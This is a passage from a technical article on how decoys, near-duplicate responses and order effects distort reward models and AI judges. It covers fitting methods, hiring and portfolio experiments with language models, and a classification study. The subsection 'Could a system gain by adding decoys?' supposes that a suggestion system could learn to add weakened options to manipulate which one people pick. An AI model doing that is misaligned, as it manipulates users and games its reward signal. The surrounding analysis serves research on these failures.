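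In the milder case discussed earlier, the prose answer lost first place to the better of two bullet-point drafts. Removing the weaker draft from the data would make the prose answer rank first again.

Xiao and colleagues partly defend standard practice. Most comparisons in real datasets have only one label, so each recorded preference is all or nothing. They show that a reward model fitted to such data gives the top score to any response that beats every other response in the data. However, that response may not be the majority's choice, because if 60% of annotators prefer a to b, a single label will still favor b 40% of the time.

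When a pair has several labels, they propose replacing them with the majority label. This would put the prose answer first, because it has a majority over both drafts. It wouldn't help with a, b and c, whose majorities form a cycle. Each of the three wins one comparison before the copy is added, but afterwards b wins two and a still wins only one. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so the score gaps no longer estimate the log odds of annotators' choices.

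### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues want a reward model's scores to stay nearly the same when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response. They call this robustness to approximate clones and prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, doesn't have it. They address this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset.

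The method places every response at a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For this, developers can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The weight w(y) of response y is the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. The loss becomes

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x over y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

with the sum running over ordered pairs of responses. A penalty on large scores uses the same weights.

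Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Now add a near-copy of the last response, at (0.9, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight, and together the two have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. This increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original, and an exact copy would only split the original's weight. In the example with a, b and c, the two copies of c would together count as one rival, and a would rank first again.

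Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if every annotator scores nearby responses similarly and every pair has enough comparisons. They also show that it approximates the fit developers would get from a dataset containing every possible response.

The test of the method used descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three groups of annotators, who differed in how much they wanted to read about romance, art and food. The largest group, with 40% of annotators, liked romance best. In one dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each description focused on romance, art or food. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth topic, restaurants, which nearly duplicates food.

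With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average scores for the three topics barely changed between the datasets. The method worked here even though the proof requires repeated comparisons and each response appeared in only one.

The researchers built this case to produce a failure, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. Ordinary descriptions of Paris may mix the topics instead of falling into separate groups. The method also depends on how developers measure similarity and define the space of possible responses. The main experiment used a cube in the embedding space, and the researchers acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. A strange response in an empty region could therefore get a large weight. Two answers that differ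 in one crucial figure might also lie very close together even though annotators score them very differently, which would break an assumption of the proof.

Weighting also cannot correct for votes split between duplicates. In the earlier set of two type 1 responses and one type 2 response, suppose developers convert each annotator's favorite into pairs in which it beats each of the other responses. The type 2 response then beats each type 1 response at odds of 4 to 3. Reducing the weight of both type 1 responses doesn't change those odds, so type 2 still gets the higher score. Developers would need to count the duplicates' votes together, or fit a model in which preferences for similar responses are correlated.

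### Would a mixture of reward functions solve the problem?

One set of scores may be too simple to represent a varied population of annotators. Developers could instead give each response a range of possible scores, or fit a separate reward function for each type of annotator.

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a probability distribution over scores. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is then

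P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about a response or judge it by different criteria.

The researchers tested the method on data that combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, without recording which criterion applied to each comparison. They then checked the reward models on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32% when the researchers ranked answers by average score, but for only 13% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was then 66%,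 compared with 68% for the standard model. The distributions therefore contained useful information about disagreement that a single score left out.

Distributional preference learning draws each response's score independently, so its score distributions don't record whether the same people like two responses. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same distribution, each gets a third of the choices, as in Plackett–Luce. Giving them different spreads can partly correct this. If "dog" scores either far above or far below zero with equal probability, while "cat" and "feline" always score close to zero, "dog" gets half of the choices and the other two get a quarter each. But this doesn't work when the responses are "dog", "hound" and "cat". "Cat" then wins only when both dog words score low, which happens a quarter of the time, although half of the population still prefers cats. Distributional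 preference learning can therefore represent some similarity effects, but not all.

A mixture over annotator types handles both cases. Let p(z) be the share of annotators of type z, and r(a, z) the score that type gives to response a. The probability of choosing a from choice set S is

P(a | S) = Σ p(z) · exp r(a, z) / Σ exp r(c, z),

where the outer sum runs over types and the inner sum over every response c in S. Suppose dog lovers give "dog" a score of 5 and the two cat words 0, while cat lovers do the reverse. With equal numbers of each, "dog" gets 49.5% of the choices from all three words, and "cat" and "feline" get about 25% each. Every annotator type obeys IIA, but the population doesn't. The same kind of model can fit Xu and colleagues' shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 while recognising that 60% of people prefer type 1.

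Fitting such a mixture requires more data than anonymous pairs, because the annotator types cannot be identified from those pairs alone, as Raheja and Pochhi also note. Combining the types into one score for training is also difficult. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations in which annotators choose a over b a third of the time. In one, everyone slightly prefers b, by a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. In the other, half of the annotators slightly prefer a and the other half strongly prefer b. If that strong preference is a score difference of 6.9, b's average lead is 3.1. Both populations produce the same pairwise data, so no method that uses only those data can recover the right average in both.

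Developers can avoid averaging by modeling each type of person separately. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each type has its own Bradley–Terry reward function and infers a new person's function from a few of their comparisons. This deals with differences between people, but the listener who wants Debussy on some evenings and Beethoven on others would need a separate type for each mood.

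Even a perfectly estimated mixture cannot violate regularity, because it is still a random utility model. The same is true of distributional preference learning. However many types it includes, a mixture that matches the cheaper beer's 31% share in Simonson's experiment can predict at most 31% after the decoy is added, but he observed 43%.

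## What does a reward model learn when a decoy or an extreme response is present?

A reward model with one fixed score per response can't represent how a decoy makes annotators favor the target. When the training data contain this effect, fitting the model raises the target's score as if the target were a better response. The attraction effect may be weak for text, so the calculations below use illustrative choice shares.

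### A decoy

Suppose annotators who see only responses A and B choose each of them half the time. D is a slightly worse version of A. When D is also on offer, 60% choose A, 36% choose B and 4% choose D. Plackett–Luce can reproduce these three shares exactly, with

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.60 / 0.36) = log(5/3) ≈ 0.51.

Based on the pair alone, the gap should be zero. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an option's utility as an intrinsic value plus a term for each other option in the set, with further terms for combinations of options. A decoy effect is then a positive term for D in A's utility, equal to 0.51 here if D affects only A. A fixed-score model has no such term, so the fit adds the 0.51 to A's own score, where it remains when D is absent.

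Training under the penalised objective then magnifies the gap. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained language model favors A over B by (5/3)¹⁰, or about 165 to 1. The decoy D, whose reward is log 15 (about 2.7) below A's, almost never appears in the output, but it still changes the balance between A and B.

Pairs without the decoy dilute the error. With equal numbers of pairs and sets of three, A wins half of the pairs and 60% of the larger sets, while B wins half and 36%. D's own score accounts for its 4%, so the fitted odds of A to B are

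(0.5 + 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.36) ≈ 1.28,

which is a score gap of 0.25.

| Choice sets that include D | A's score lead | Odds of A to B after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 165 to 1 |
| Half | 0.25 | 12 to 1 |
| One in ten | 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 |

Small effects also matter less than these shares suggest. In the rent experiment by Dumbalska and colleagues, switching between opposing decoys changed the log odds by about 0.2, so a single decoy would change them by roughly 0.1. If every choice set contained that decoy, the trained odds would be 2.7 to 1.

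### An extreme response

Suppose the third response is instead E, an extreme answer that makes A the middle option. A and B still split evenly as a pair. With E present, 50% choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose E. The gap between A and B is again log(50/30), or 0.51, and the trained odds are 165 to 1. With equal numbers of pairs and sets of three, the gap is log 1.25, or 0.22, and the odds are about 9 to 1, slightly less than for the decoy.

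The language model also loses variety. Annotators might split evenly between any two of these responses if they saw only those two. But if developers train only on the sets of three, and the starting model produces all three responses equally often, the trained model gives the middle response 99% of the time.

First choices can make a compromise effect look much smaller than it is. People who want the extreme answer, E, would normally prefer A to B, since A is closer to E. Without a compromise effect, E would then take its 20% entirely from A, leaving A with 30% and B with 50%, so A's fitted reward would be 0.51 below B's. In that case, the compromise effect has moved the fitted gap by about 1.0, although half of that only offsets the votes A lost to E.

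Rankings would show the full shift. If everyone who chooses E puts A second, 70% of annotators rank A above B, compared with 50% when the two appear alone. Scores fitted to those comparisons would differ by log(7/3), or 0.85, and the trained odds would be about 4,800 to 1. If everyone who chooses E puts B second instead, half of the annotators rank A above B and the fitted scores would be equal. The same first choices can therefore come from annotators who changed their order of A and B or from annotators who didn't.

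### Does splitting rankings into pairs help?

Developers can safely split complete rankings into pairs when annotators rank responses as Plackett–Luce assumes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that fitting the pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge to the right answer when scores are linear in known features, although fitting whole rankings uses the data more efficiently.

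Partial rankings are riskier. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that splitting them into all available pairs can leave an error that more data won't remove. The three replies to the student in the first section had scores with exponentials of 6, 3 and 1. If annotators with no context effects name only the worst reply, and developers record that the other two beat it, the fitted odds of the best reply over the worst are 9.3 to 1 instead of the correct 6 to 1.

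Duplicates and decoys both make even complete rankings violate Plackett–Luce, but splitting the rankings into pairs removes the distortion only for duplicates. With "dog", "cat" and "feline", the comparisons between "dog" and "cat" stay at 50:50. A decoy changes how often annotators rank A above B, so the distortion remains after splitting. If 60% now rank A above B, fitting those comparisons gives a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41, and trained odds of about 58 to 1.

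Developers usually fit the reward model to the comparisons with D as well, and these also affect the gap. The table shows two populations of annotators who rank A, B and D. In the first, D doesn't affect how anyone orders A and B. In the second, 10% of annotators put A above B because D is present.

| Ranking, best to worst | No decoy effect | Decoy effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 30% | 40% |
| A, D, B | 20% | 20% |
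| B, A, D | 46% | 36% |
| D, B, A | 4% | 4% |

First choices in the second population are split 60%, 36% and 4%, as before. In both populations, A beats D 96% of the time and B beats D 76% of the time. The next table compares the fitted gaps with those for "dog" and "cat", assuming that people order "cat" and "feline" at random.

| Data and fit | Dog's lead over cat | A's lead over B, no decoy effect | A's lead over B, decoy effect |
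|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite of three, Plackett–Luce | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Ranking, only the pair in question | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Ranking, split into all pairs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Whole ranking, Plackett–Luce | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

For the decoy, splitting gives a larger gap than fitting first choices does, and about half of that larger gap would appear without any context effect. The standard fit ranks responses by total wins, and A beats D more often than B does, so A scores higher than B even when annotators are evenly divided between them. At β = 0.1, the trained odds of A over B are about 26 to 1 without the decoy effect and almost 800 to 1 with it.

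In this example, the decoy effect brings the data closer to what fixed scores can fit, so developers wouldn't detect it by looking for poor fit. If each response has a fixed score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. Around the loop from A to B to D and back to A, they add up to −2.03 without the decoy effect and −1.62 with it.

These calculations assume that the reward model can distinguish A from D. If D has a flaw that annotators notice but the reward model's features don't capture, it must give A and D the same score. In the split rankings with a decoy effect, A beats B 60% of the time and D beats B 24% of the time, averaging 42%. Although the decoy makes annotators like A more, it lowers A's score in the reward model. The score A shares with D is 0.32 below B's, and training then favors B over A by about 25 to 1.

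*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a general trade-off of this kind. It divides a reward model's excess loss into information that the model's features discard and disagreement that no set of scores can fit. Richer features discard less information but can expose more of the disagreement. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail. The paper's theory attributes the disagreement to differences between annotators, but the rule about loops applies to any preference data, including data with decoys.

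### When do the errors cancel?

If decoys for A and decoys for B are equally common and equally strong, their effects on the gap between A and B cancel. Suppose a decoy inferior to B reverses the earlier shares, giving B 60% and A 36%, and every choice set contains one decoy. The fitted gap then depends on the proportion of decoys that are inferior to A.

| Decoys that favor A | A's score lead | Odds of A to B after training |
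|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 21 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.51 | 165 to 1 |

The table also applies to two styles of answer, such as bullet points and prose, if the reward model scores each style consistently. Random errors for individual responses mostly average out in a large dataset, but an error that consistently favors bullet points remains, and more data of the same kind only makes the reward model learn it more reliably.

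The errors must also cancel within each kind of prompt that the reward model can distinguish. If decoys favour bullet points on coding questions and prose on essay questions, the errors may cancel overall while the reward model still learns both.

An imbalance arises easily when one language model supplies all the responses. Suppose 80% of its samples use bullet points and 20% use prose. Among sets of three that contain both styles, those with two bulleted answers are four times as common as those with two prose answers. If the extra response always acts as a decoy for its own style, 80% of the decoys favor bullet points, so bullet points lead by 0.30. The language model only has to use bullet points more often for this to happen, even if it is no worse at them than at prose.

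Extra responses that are just as good have the opposite effect when annotators pick a favorite, because they split the vote. Suppose some of the extra bulleted answers are decoys with the earlier shares, and the rest are duplicates that leave prose with half of the choices. The two errors cancel when about 58% of the extra answers are decoys. Prose gets the higher score below that share, and bullet points get it above. An accurate score gap in such a dataset could therefore be a coincidence that ends when sample quality changes.

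With the compromise effect, errors tend to accumulate in favor of typical responses. Suppose a response is longer than a fraction q of the language model's answers to the same prompt. If it appears with two independent samples, the chance that one is shorter and the other longer is

2q(1 − q).

When three answers are sampled at random from a language model, an answer of median length has a 50% chance of falling between the other two in length, while one at the 10th or 90th percentile has an 18% chance. If annotators favor the middle length in a set, answers of typical length benefit most often. A reward model could then learn to overrate the language model's usual length.

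Repeated rounds of data collection could strengthen some of these errors. After training on scores that favor bullet points, the language model produces more bulleted answers, including weak ones. If the weak ones act as decoys, annotators favor bullet points even more in the next round. Duplicates counteract this cycle when annotators pick favorites, because answers in a more common style split the vote more often. Weakened copies are therefore more likely than equally good ones to make a style keep spreading.

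### Could a system gain by adding decoys?

Some systems choose which options people see and then learn from what they pick. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) studies how adding options could make a target option the favorite of as many people as possible. Context effects allow added options to change which of the original options a person is most likely to choose, which can't happen if that person's choices satisfy IIA. Finding the best options to add is computationally hard in general, but easier under some restrictions.

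Training a language model with an ordinary reward model gives it no direct incentive to produce decoys, because the reward model scores each response separately and a deliberately weakened response earns a low score. The incentive changes if the system is rewarded when someone picks from a set of responses it generated. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several messages to a customer-service agent, who can send one or write their own. The agent's choice then serves as training data.

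Suppose the agent uses a single suggestion half the time and otherwise writes their own message. After a weaker version of the suggestion is added, the agent chooses the original 60% of the time, the weaker version 4% and their own message 36%. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 64%. If IIA held and the weaker version still got 4%, the rate would rise only to 52%. Most of the gain comes from the weaker version making the original look better, even though the agent has received nothing more useful.

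*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* analysed diamond sales at a large online jeweller. It estimated that shoppers detected that one diamond dominated another only 11% to 25% of the time, but that when they did, the better diamond's rate of sale rose by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. It also estimated that the decoy effect increased the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%. The estimates come from a statistical model of one retailer's sales, and diamonds are much easier to compare attribute by attribute than written answers.

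Search engines are closer to language models because they select texts to show together. *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff in which assessors saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. When one irrelevant document was clearly worse than the other, assessors tended to rate the better of the two as more relevant. The paper, a pilot study, also warns that biased behavior can enter training data and magnify a system's existing biases.

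*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports a regression that controlled for a result's position, the search task and the student searching. The coefficient was 0.36 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.49) for the presence of a decoy and −0.21 for moving from first to second place. The association with decoys is substantial, but it may not be entirely causal, because a result with a decoy is by definition better than a similar result and so may also be better than average in ways the regression doesn't measure.

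None of these studies shows a language model learning to add decoys. Learning this would be easier for a system that writes all its suggestions together, because it could weaken one while keeping another intact. A system that samples each suggestion independently can't coordinate them this way, though it may still produce decoys by accident.

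## Do AI judges show the same effects?

AI judges' choices depend on the other options in the set, but not always in the way people's do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed an attraction effect when they chose between job candidates described by a few simple qualifications. Tests from 2026 mostly find a similarity effect, along with shifts that vary from question to question and match none of the three human effects.

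A language model usually answers a multiple-choice question by producing a label such as A or B. It computes a score u for each possible next token, and the probability of label a is proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the output is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is the formula for random utility with Gumbel noise. The probabilities for any single prompt therefore fit the Plackett–Luce model exactly. But the language model computes u(a) from the whole prompt, which includes the other options. If adding C changes u(a) − u(b), the odds of A to B change and IIA fails.

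The log odds of choosing A over B are (u(a) − u(b))/τ, so halving the temperature doubles any shift in them. At a temperature of zero, the model always produces the label with the highest score. Adding C then changes the choice between A and B only if it changes which of them scores higher, which is most likely when their scores were already close.

### Order effects can look like context effects

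In an order effect, a judge's choice depends on the order in which the options appear. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Independent random errors alone can't explain this rate, because a judge that picks A with probability p in either order would reverse its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

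Adding an option also adds a position, so an order effect can look like a context effect. Suppose a judge always picks the last option. Averaged over all orders, the target wins half the time in pairs and a third of the time in sets of three. The added option seems to lower the target's win rate by 17 percentage points, although the judge's choices don't depend on the content of the options.

Averaging over orders doesn't completely solve the problem, as Bakshi and colleagues note. Suppose a judge picks a random position 30% of the time and otherwise chooses in proportion to fixed weights, 6 for A and 3 for B. With a weak third option (weight 1), the judge picks A 52% of the time and B 31%, for odds of 1.68. With a strong third option (weight 21), it picks A 24% of the time and B 17%, for odds of 1.41. The log odds of A over B differ by 0.17 between the two cases, even though the judge has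 no context effect.

### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training language models to follow instructions gives them human biases. One test copied the design that Huber, Payne and Puto used for the attraction effect. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or houses, each with a price and a quality rating, and the researchers presented the options in every order. The score in the table is the target's share of choices with a decoy minus its share without one, so a positive score indicates a violation of regularity.

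| Model | Extra training | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | None | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | None | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 |
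| GPT-4, with one example in the prompt | Instructions and human feedback | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the extra training introduces or amplifies the bias. The scores did rise in most comparisons, but in the GPT-3 family they mainly rose from negative values to around zero. The original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, which by itself would give a score of −0.17. Much of the apparent increase in the decoy effect may therefore come from the newer models no longer doing this. Flan-T5's score was negative for a different reason. It chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so its score couldn't rise, and it sometimes switched to a decoy that cost even more. GPT-4's score of 0.38 is the strongest evidence for an attraction effect, but the effect appeared only when the target was the expensive product.

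*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) controlled for order more fully. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a recruiter choosing between candidates for six jobs, each with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had 2 and 5 years, so it was worse than the first candidate on both qualifications but better than the second in patient care. The researchers averaged the choices over all six orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4 100 times per order.

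The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of six with GPT-4. The exception was a mechanical engineering job, where one qualification was an academic degree. When the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the effect appeared there too.

They then moved the decoy through every combination of qualifications. Candidates worse than only one of the original two helped that one, while candidates worse than both made little difference. A wider range of added candidates affected GPT-4's choices than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. For instance, adding a candidate with 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other helped the more balanced of the original two. Adding a candidate who was better than the target but ineligible because they had no work permit also tended to help the target, though less consistently.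 The unavailable battery had a similar effect in Simonson's experiment.

Gender, though unrelated to the job, also changed the decoy's effect with GPT-3.5. The decoy helped the target only when both had the same gender, which the prompt showed only by "his" or "her". With GPT-4, gender made no consistent difference.

The researchers added a warning to the prompt that fully explained the attraction effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it. On average, this made no significant difference for either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs, such as house cleaner, and slightly increased it for others. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either. These comparisons covered only six jobs, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

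### People and their digital twins

Newer models may reproduce a well-known experiment because they have read about it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by writing new product descriptions. They compared 501 people with their "digital twins", copies of GPT-4.1 each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Each person and twin chose a printer, a television and a phone plan, all described by price and quality. One choice was between two options, another included an attraction decoy, and the third included an extreme option.

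| Effect on the target's share of all choices | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction decoy | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Extreme option | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

Because of how the researchers coded the sets, each coefficient is half the change in log odds. The decoy therefore raised people's log odds of choosing the target by about 0.36. The twins showed no attraction effect, and the extreme option lowered the target's share among them.

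Peng and colleagues interpret the twins' results as a sign that the twins are more rational than people. The attraction result fits that interpretation, but the compromise result is weaker evidence for it. The analysis measured only the target's share of all choices, which can fall even when there is a compromise effect. The twins also chose the target much more often than people did, which left less room for its share to increase.

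A separate experiment in the same project, which tested whether people and twins tend to keep a default option, supports the worry about familiar material. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous organ-donation question, where people showed none. When the question was a newly worded one about green energy, people showed the effect but the twins didn't. A language model's response to a textbook decoy may therefore be a poor guide to how it judges new responses.

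### The Jev study

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju published a much larger test of a different kind of system in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the analysis before making 299,463 calls to the model. The task was classification, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request, so each text had a right answer.

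For each text, the researchers took the right answer and the wrong answer that Jev had rated most likely in a preliminary run. They then added a third option and measured how the log odds between the first two changed. This analysis covered 647 texts for which Jev had given both answers a probability of at least 5% in that run.

Jev's probabilities vary even between identical calls, which makes any change look larger than it is. The researchers therefore ran every option set twice and calculated

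(observed shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where n₃ is the difference between the two runs with three options and n₂ is the difference between the two runs with two. If the noise is independent from call to call, the average of this quantity is the average squared shift without noise. Its square root gives the typical shift in the table, where the range covers two sets of customer requests.

| Added option | Typical shift in log odds | Average shift toward the right answer |
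|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
| Label similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

Every kind of added option changed the odds by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 on the same scale. Even the news topics did so, although Jev gave them at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.2 on this scale moves a probability of 70% by about 4 percentage points, which is much more than the news topics took, so one of the two original answers must have gained probability. This implies that both regularity and IIA fail for individual texts.

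For most added options, the odds moved in different directions for different texts, so the average shift is much smaller than the typical shift for a single text. The paraphrase moved the odds in a much more consistent direction, so a reward model would be more likely to learn its effect.

The labels similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and so helped the right answer. This is a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect would have helped the wrong answer. Labels similar to the right answer had no detectable average effect when listed last. When listed first, they moved the odds toward the right answer by 0.10, the opposite of a similarity effect. The study didn't include decoys built to be worse than one option on every attribute, so it isn't a strict test of attraction.

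The paraphrases tested how Jev handles near-duplicates. The table compares its average probabilities with two predictions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| After: constant odds | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After: perfect duplicates | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After: Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Jev came close to the ideal for the right answer, which lost hardly any probability to the paraphrase. But the paraphrase and the original wording should have split their combined probability equally, and the paraphrase got only about a third of it. For a quarter of the texts, the paraphrase scored higher than the original, so small differences in wording still mattered.

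The shifts grew as the list got longer. The researchers lengthened it with either unrelated labels or other labels from the same set, and when the set ran out, they added unrelated ones.

| Number of options | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, labels from the same set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

A shift of 1 in the log-odds moves a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. With 255 options, unrelated labels also pushed the odds against the right answer and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Judges rarely compare more than a few responses, so the results for short lists are more relevant to preference data. When one option was added, Jev's top choice for banking messages changed 5% to 6% of the time, or 15% if the added option was a paraphrase. Between identical calls, it changed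 1% of the time.

Some of the changes may be reasonable for classification. If a list contains "card arrival" and someone adds "card delivery estimate", the new label suggests a narrower meaning for the old one. A new response doesn't normally change the meaning of an existing response, but it can change what a judge notices, for example by showing that the existing response left something out. The changes seen with unrelated news topics are harder to justify for either reason.

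### Portfolios, surveys and earlier items in the prompt

Preference tasks without a right answer also produce large shifts. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, with a lower return and higher risk. If D is the resulting change in the log odds between the original two, their index is

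2 / (1 + exp|D|),

which equals 1 if the odds stay the same. They corrected for order by swapping the portfolios' positions. The average index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. These values correspond roughly to shifts of 2.7 and 0.16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 and GPT-4o scored 0.30, which correspond to about 1.1 and 1.7.

The added portfolio was worse than both originals and gave neither an advantage, so these shifts aren't attraction effects. In the hiring experiment, candidates who were worse than both originals had little influence. The models seemed to understand the portfolios, since every model gave the higher probability to whichever portfolio was better on both return and risk, when there was one. Buchanan and Foster say the order of preference stayed fairly stable and mainly the strength of preference changed.

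They suggest that the same sensitivity to position lies behind both the order effects and the IIA violations. Not all the models fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an extreme order effect but one of the better IIA scores, at 0.80, while Gemma 2 9B had a fairly small order effect but scored only 0.33 on IIA. The scale of the index may explain part of the variation. Gemma 4's log odds changed almost 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's for the same difference in portfolio value, so an equal disturbance in how the two models value portfolios would give Gemma 4 a much lower index. The models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

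*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar problem with survey questions. In its example, a model rates how important family is in life. Without "not at all important" on the list, the model gives "very important" 75% and "not very important" 15%. Adding it changes the shares to 84% and 7%, so the odds rise from 5:1 to 12:1. The extreme answer therefore lowers the share of the answer next to it, the reverse of a compromise effect. It also raises the share of "very important", which violates regularity. Position could be partly responsible, since "not very important" comes last on the list only when the extreme answer is missing.

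Earlier material in a prompt can change a model's choice even when the options stay the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models on the theory that people first put a decision into a category and then focus on the features that matter in that category, such as price or quality. Cues attached to earlier items in the prompt shifted the models' choices on a later, neutral question in the direction seen in people. But the models' sensitivity to features changed as the theory predicts in only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue, so the theory's explanation of human choice mostly didn't fit the models.

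The effect of earlier items remained strong in frontier models, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. The study suggests that a judge's verdict could depend on example comparisons in its prompt, or on responses it rated earlier in the same conversation. It didn't test added options, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes attraction or compromise effects worse.

### Judges choosing between AI responses

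Bakshi and colleagues ran the test closest to real preference data. AI judges picked the best of three answers, two of which came from related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, the researchers replaced one of the related answers with one of matched strength from another lab's model. Matching for strength removes most of the distortion caused by judges sometimes picking a position at random.

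The presence of the related answer raised the log odds of the unrelated answer over the remaining one by 0.10 on average. The two judges that were not used to choose the replacements gave the same average, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.17. This small similarity effect multiplies the odds by about 1.1, compared with about 1.5 for people rating the two versions of Claude in PRISM.

The judges may not cause all of the shift. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues note that this could shift the pooled odds even if every choice followed Luce's rule. That part of the shift wouldn't distort a reward model, which scores each response to a particular prompt, but a real context effect would.

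Judges can also rank several responses at once. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o to rank six or seven responses. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labeled by people, its direct rankings agreed with the human choice for 86.8% of pairs. When GPT-4o compared the responses in pairs before writing the ranking, agreement fell to 83.7%. The direct rankings also had the most position bias, so a judge's ranking can be accurate and still depend on the order in which the responses appear. The study didn't test whether adding a response changed how the others were ranked relative to each other.

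*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to test AI judges for these effects. A judge ranks A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the researchers check whether A and B swap ranks. A and B appear in the same positions in both prompts, so a preference for the first position can't explain a reversal. The test would need repeated runs of each set, because a judge that varies between identical calls will sometimes reverse A and B by chance. It would miss changes in the strength of a preference that don't reverse the order.

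### Does scoring each option separately help?

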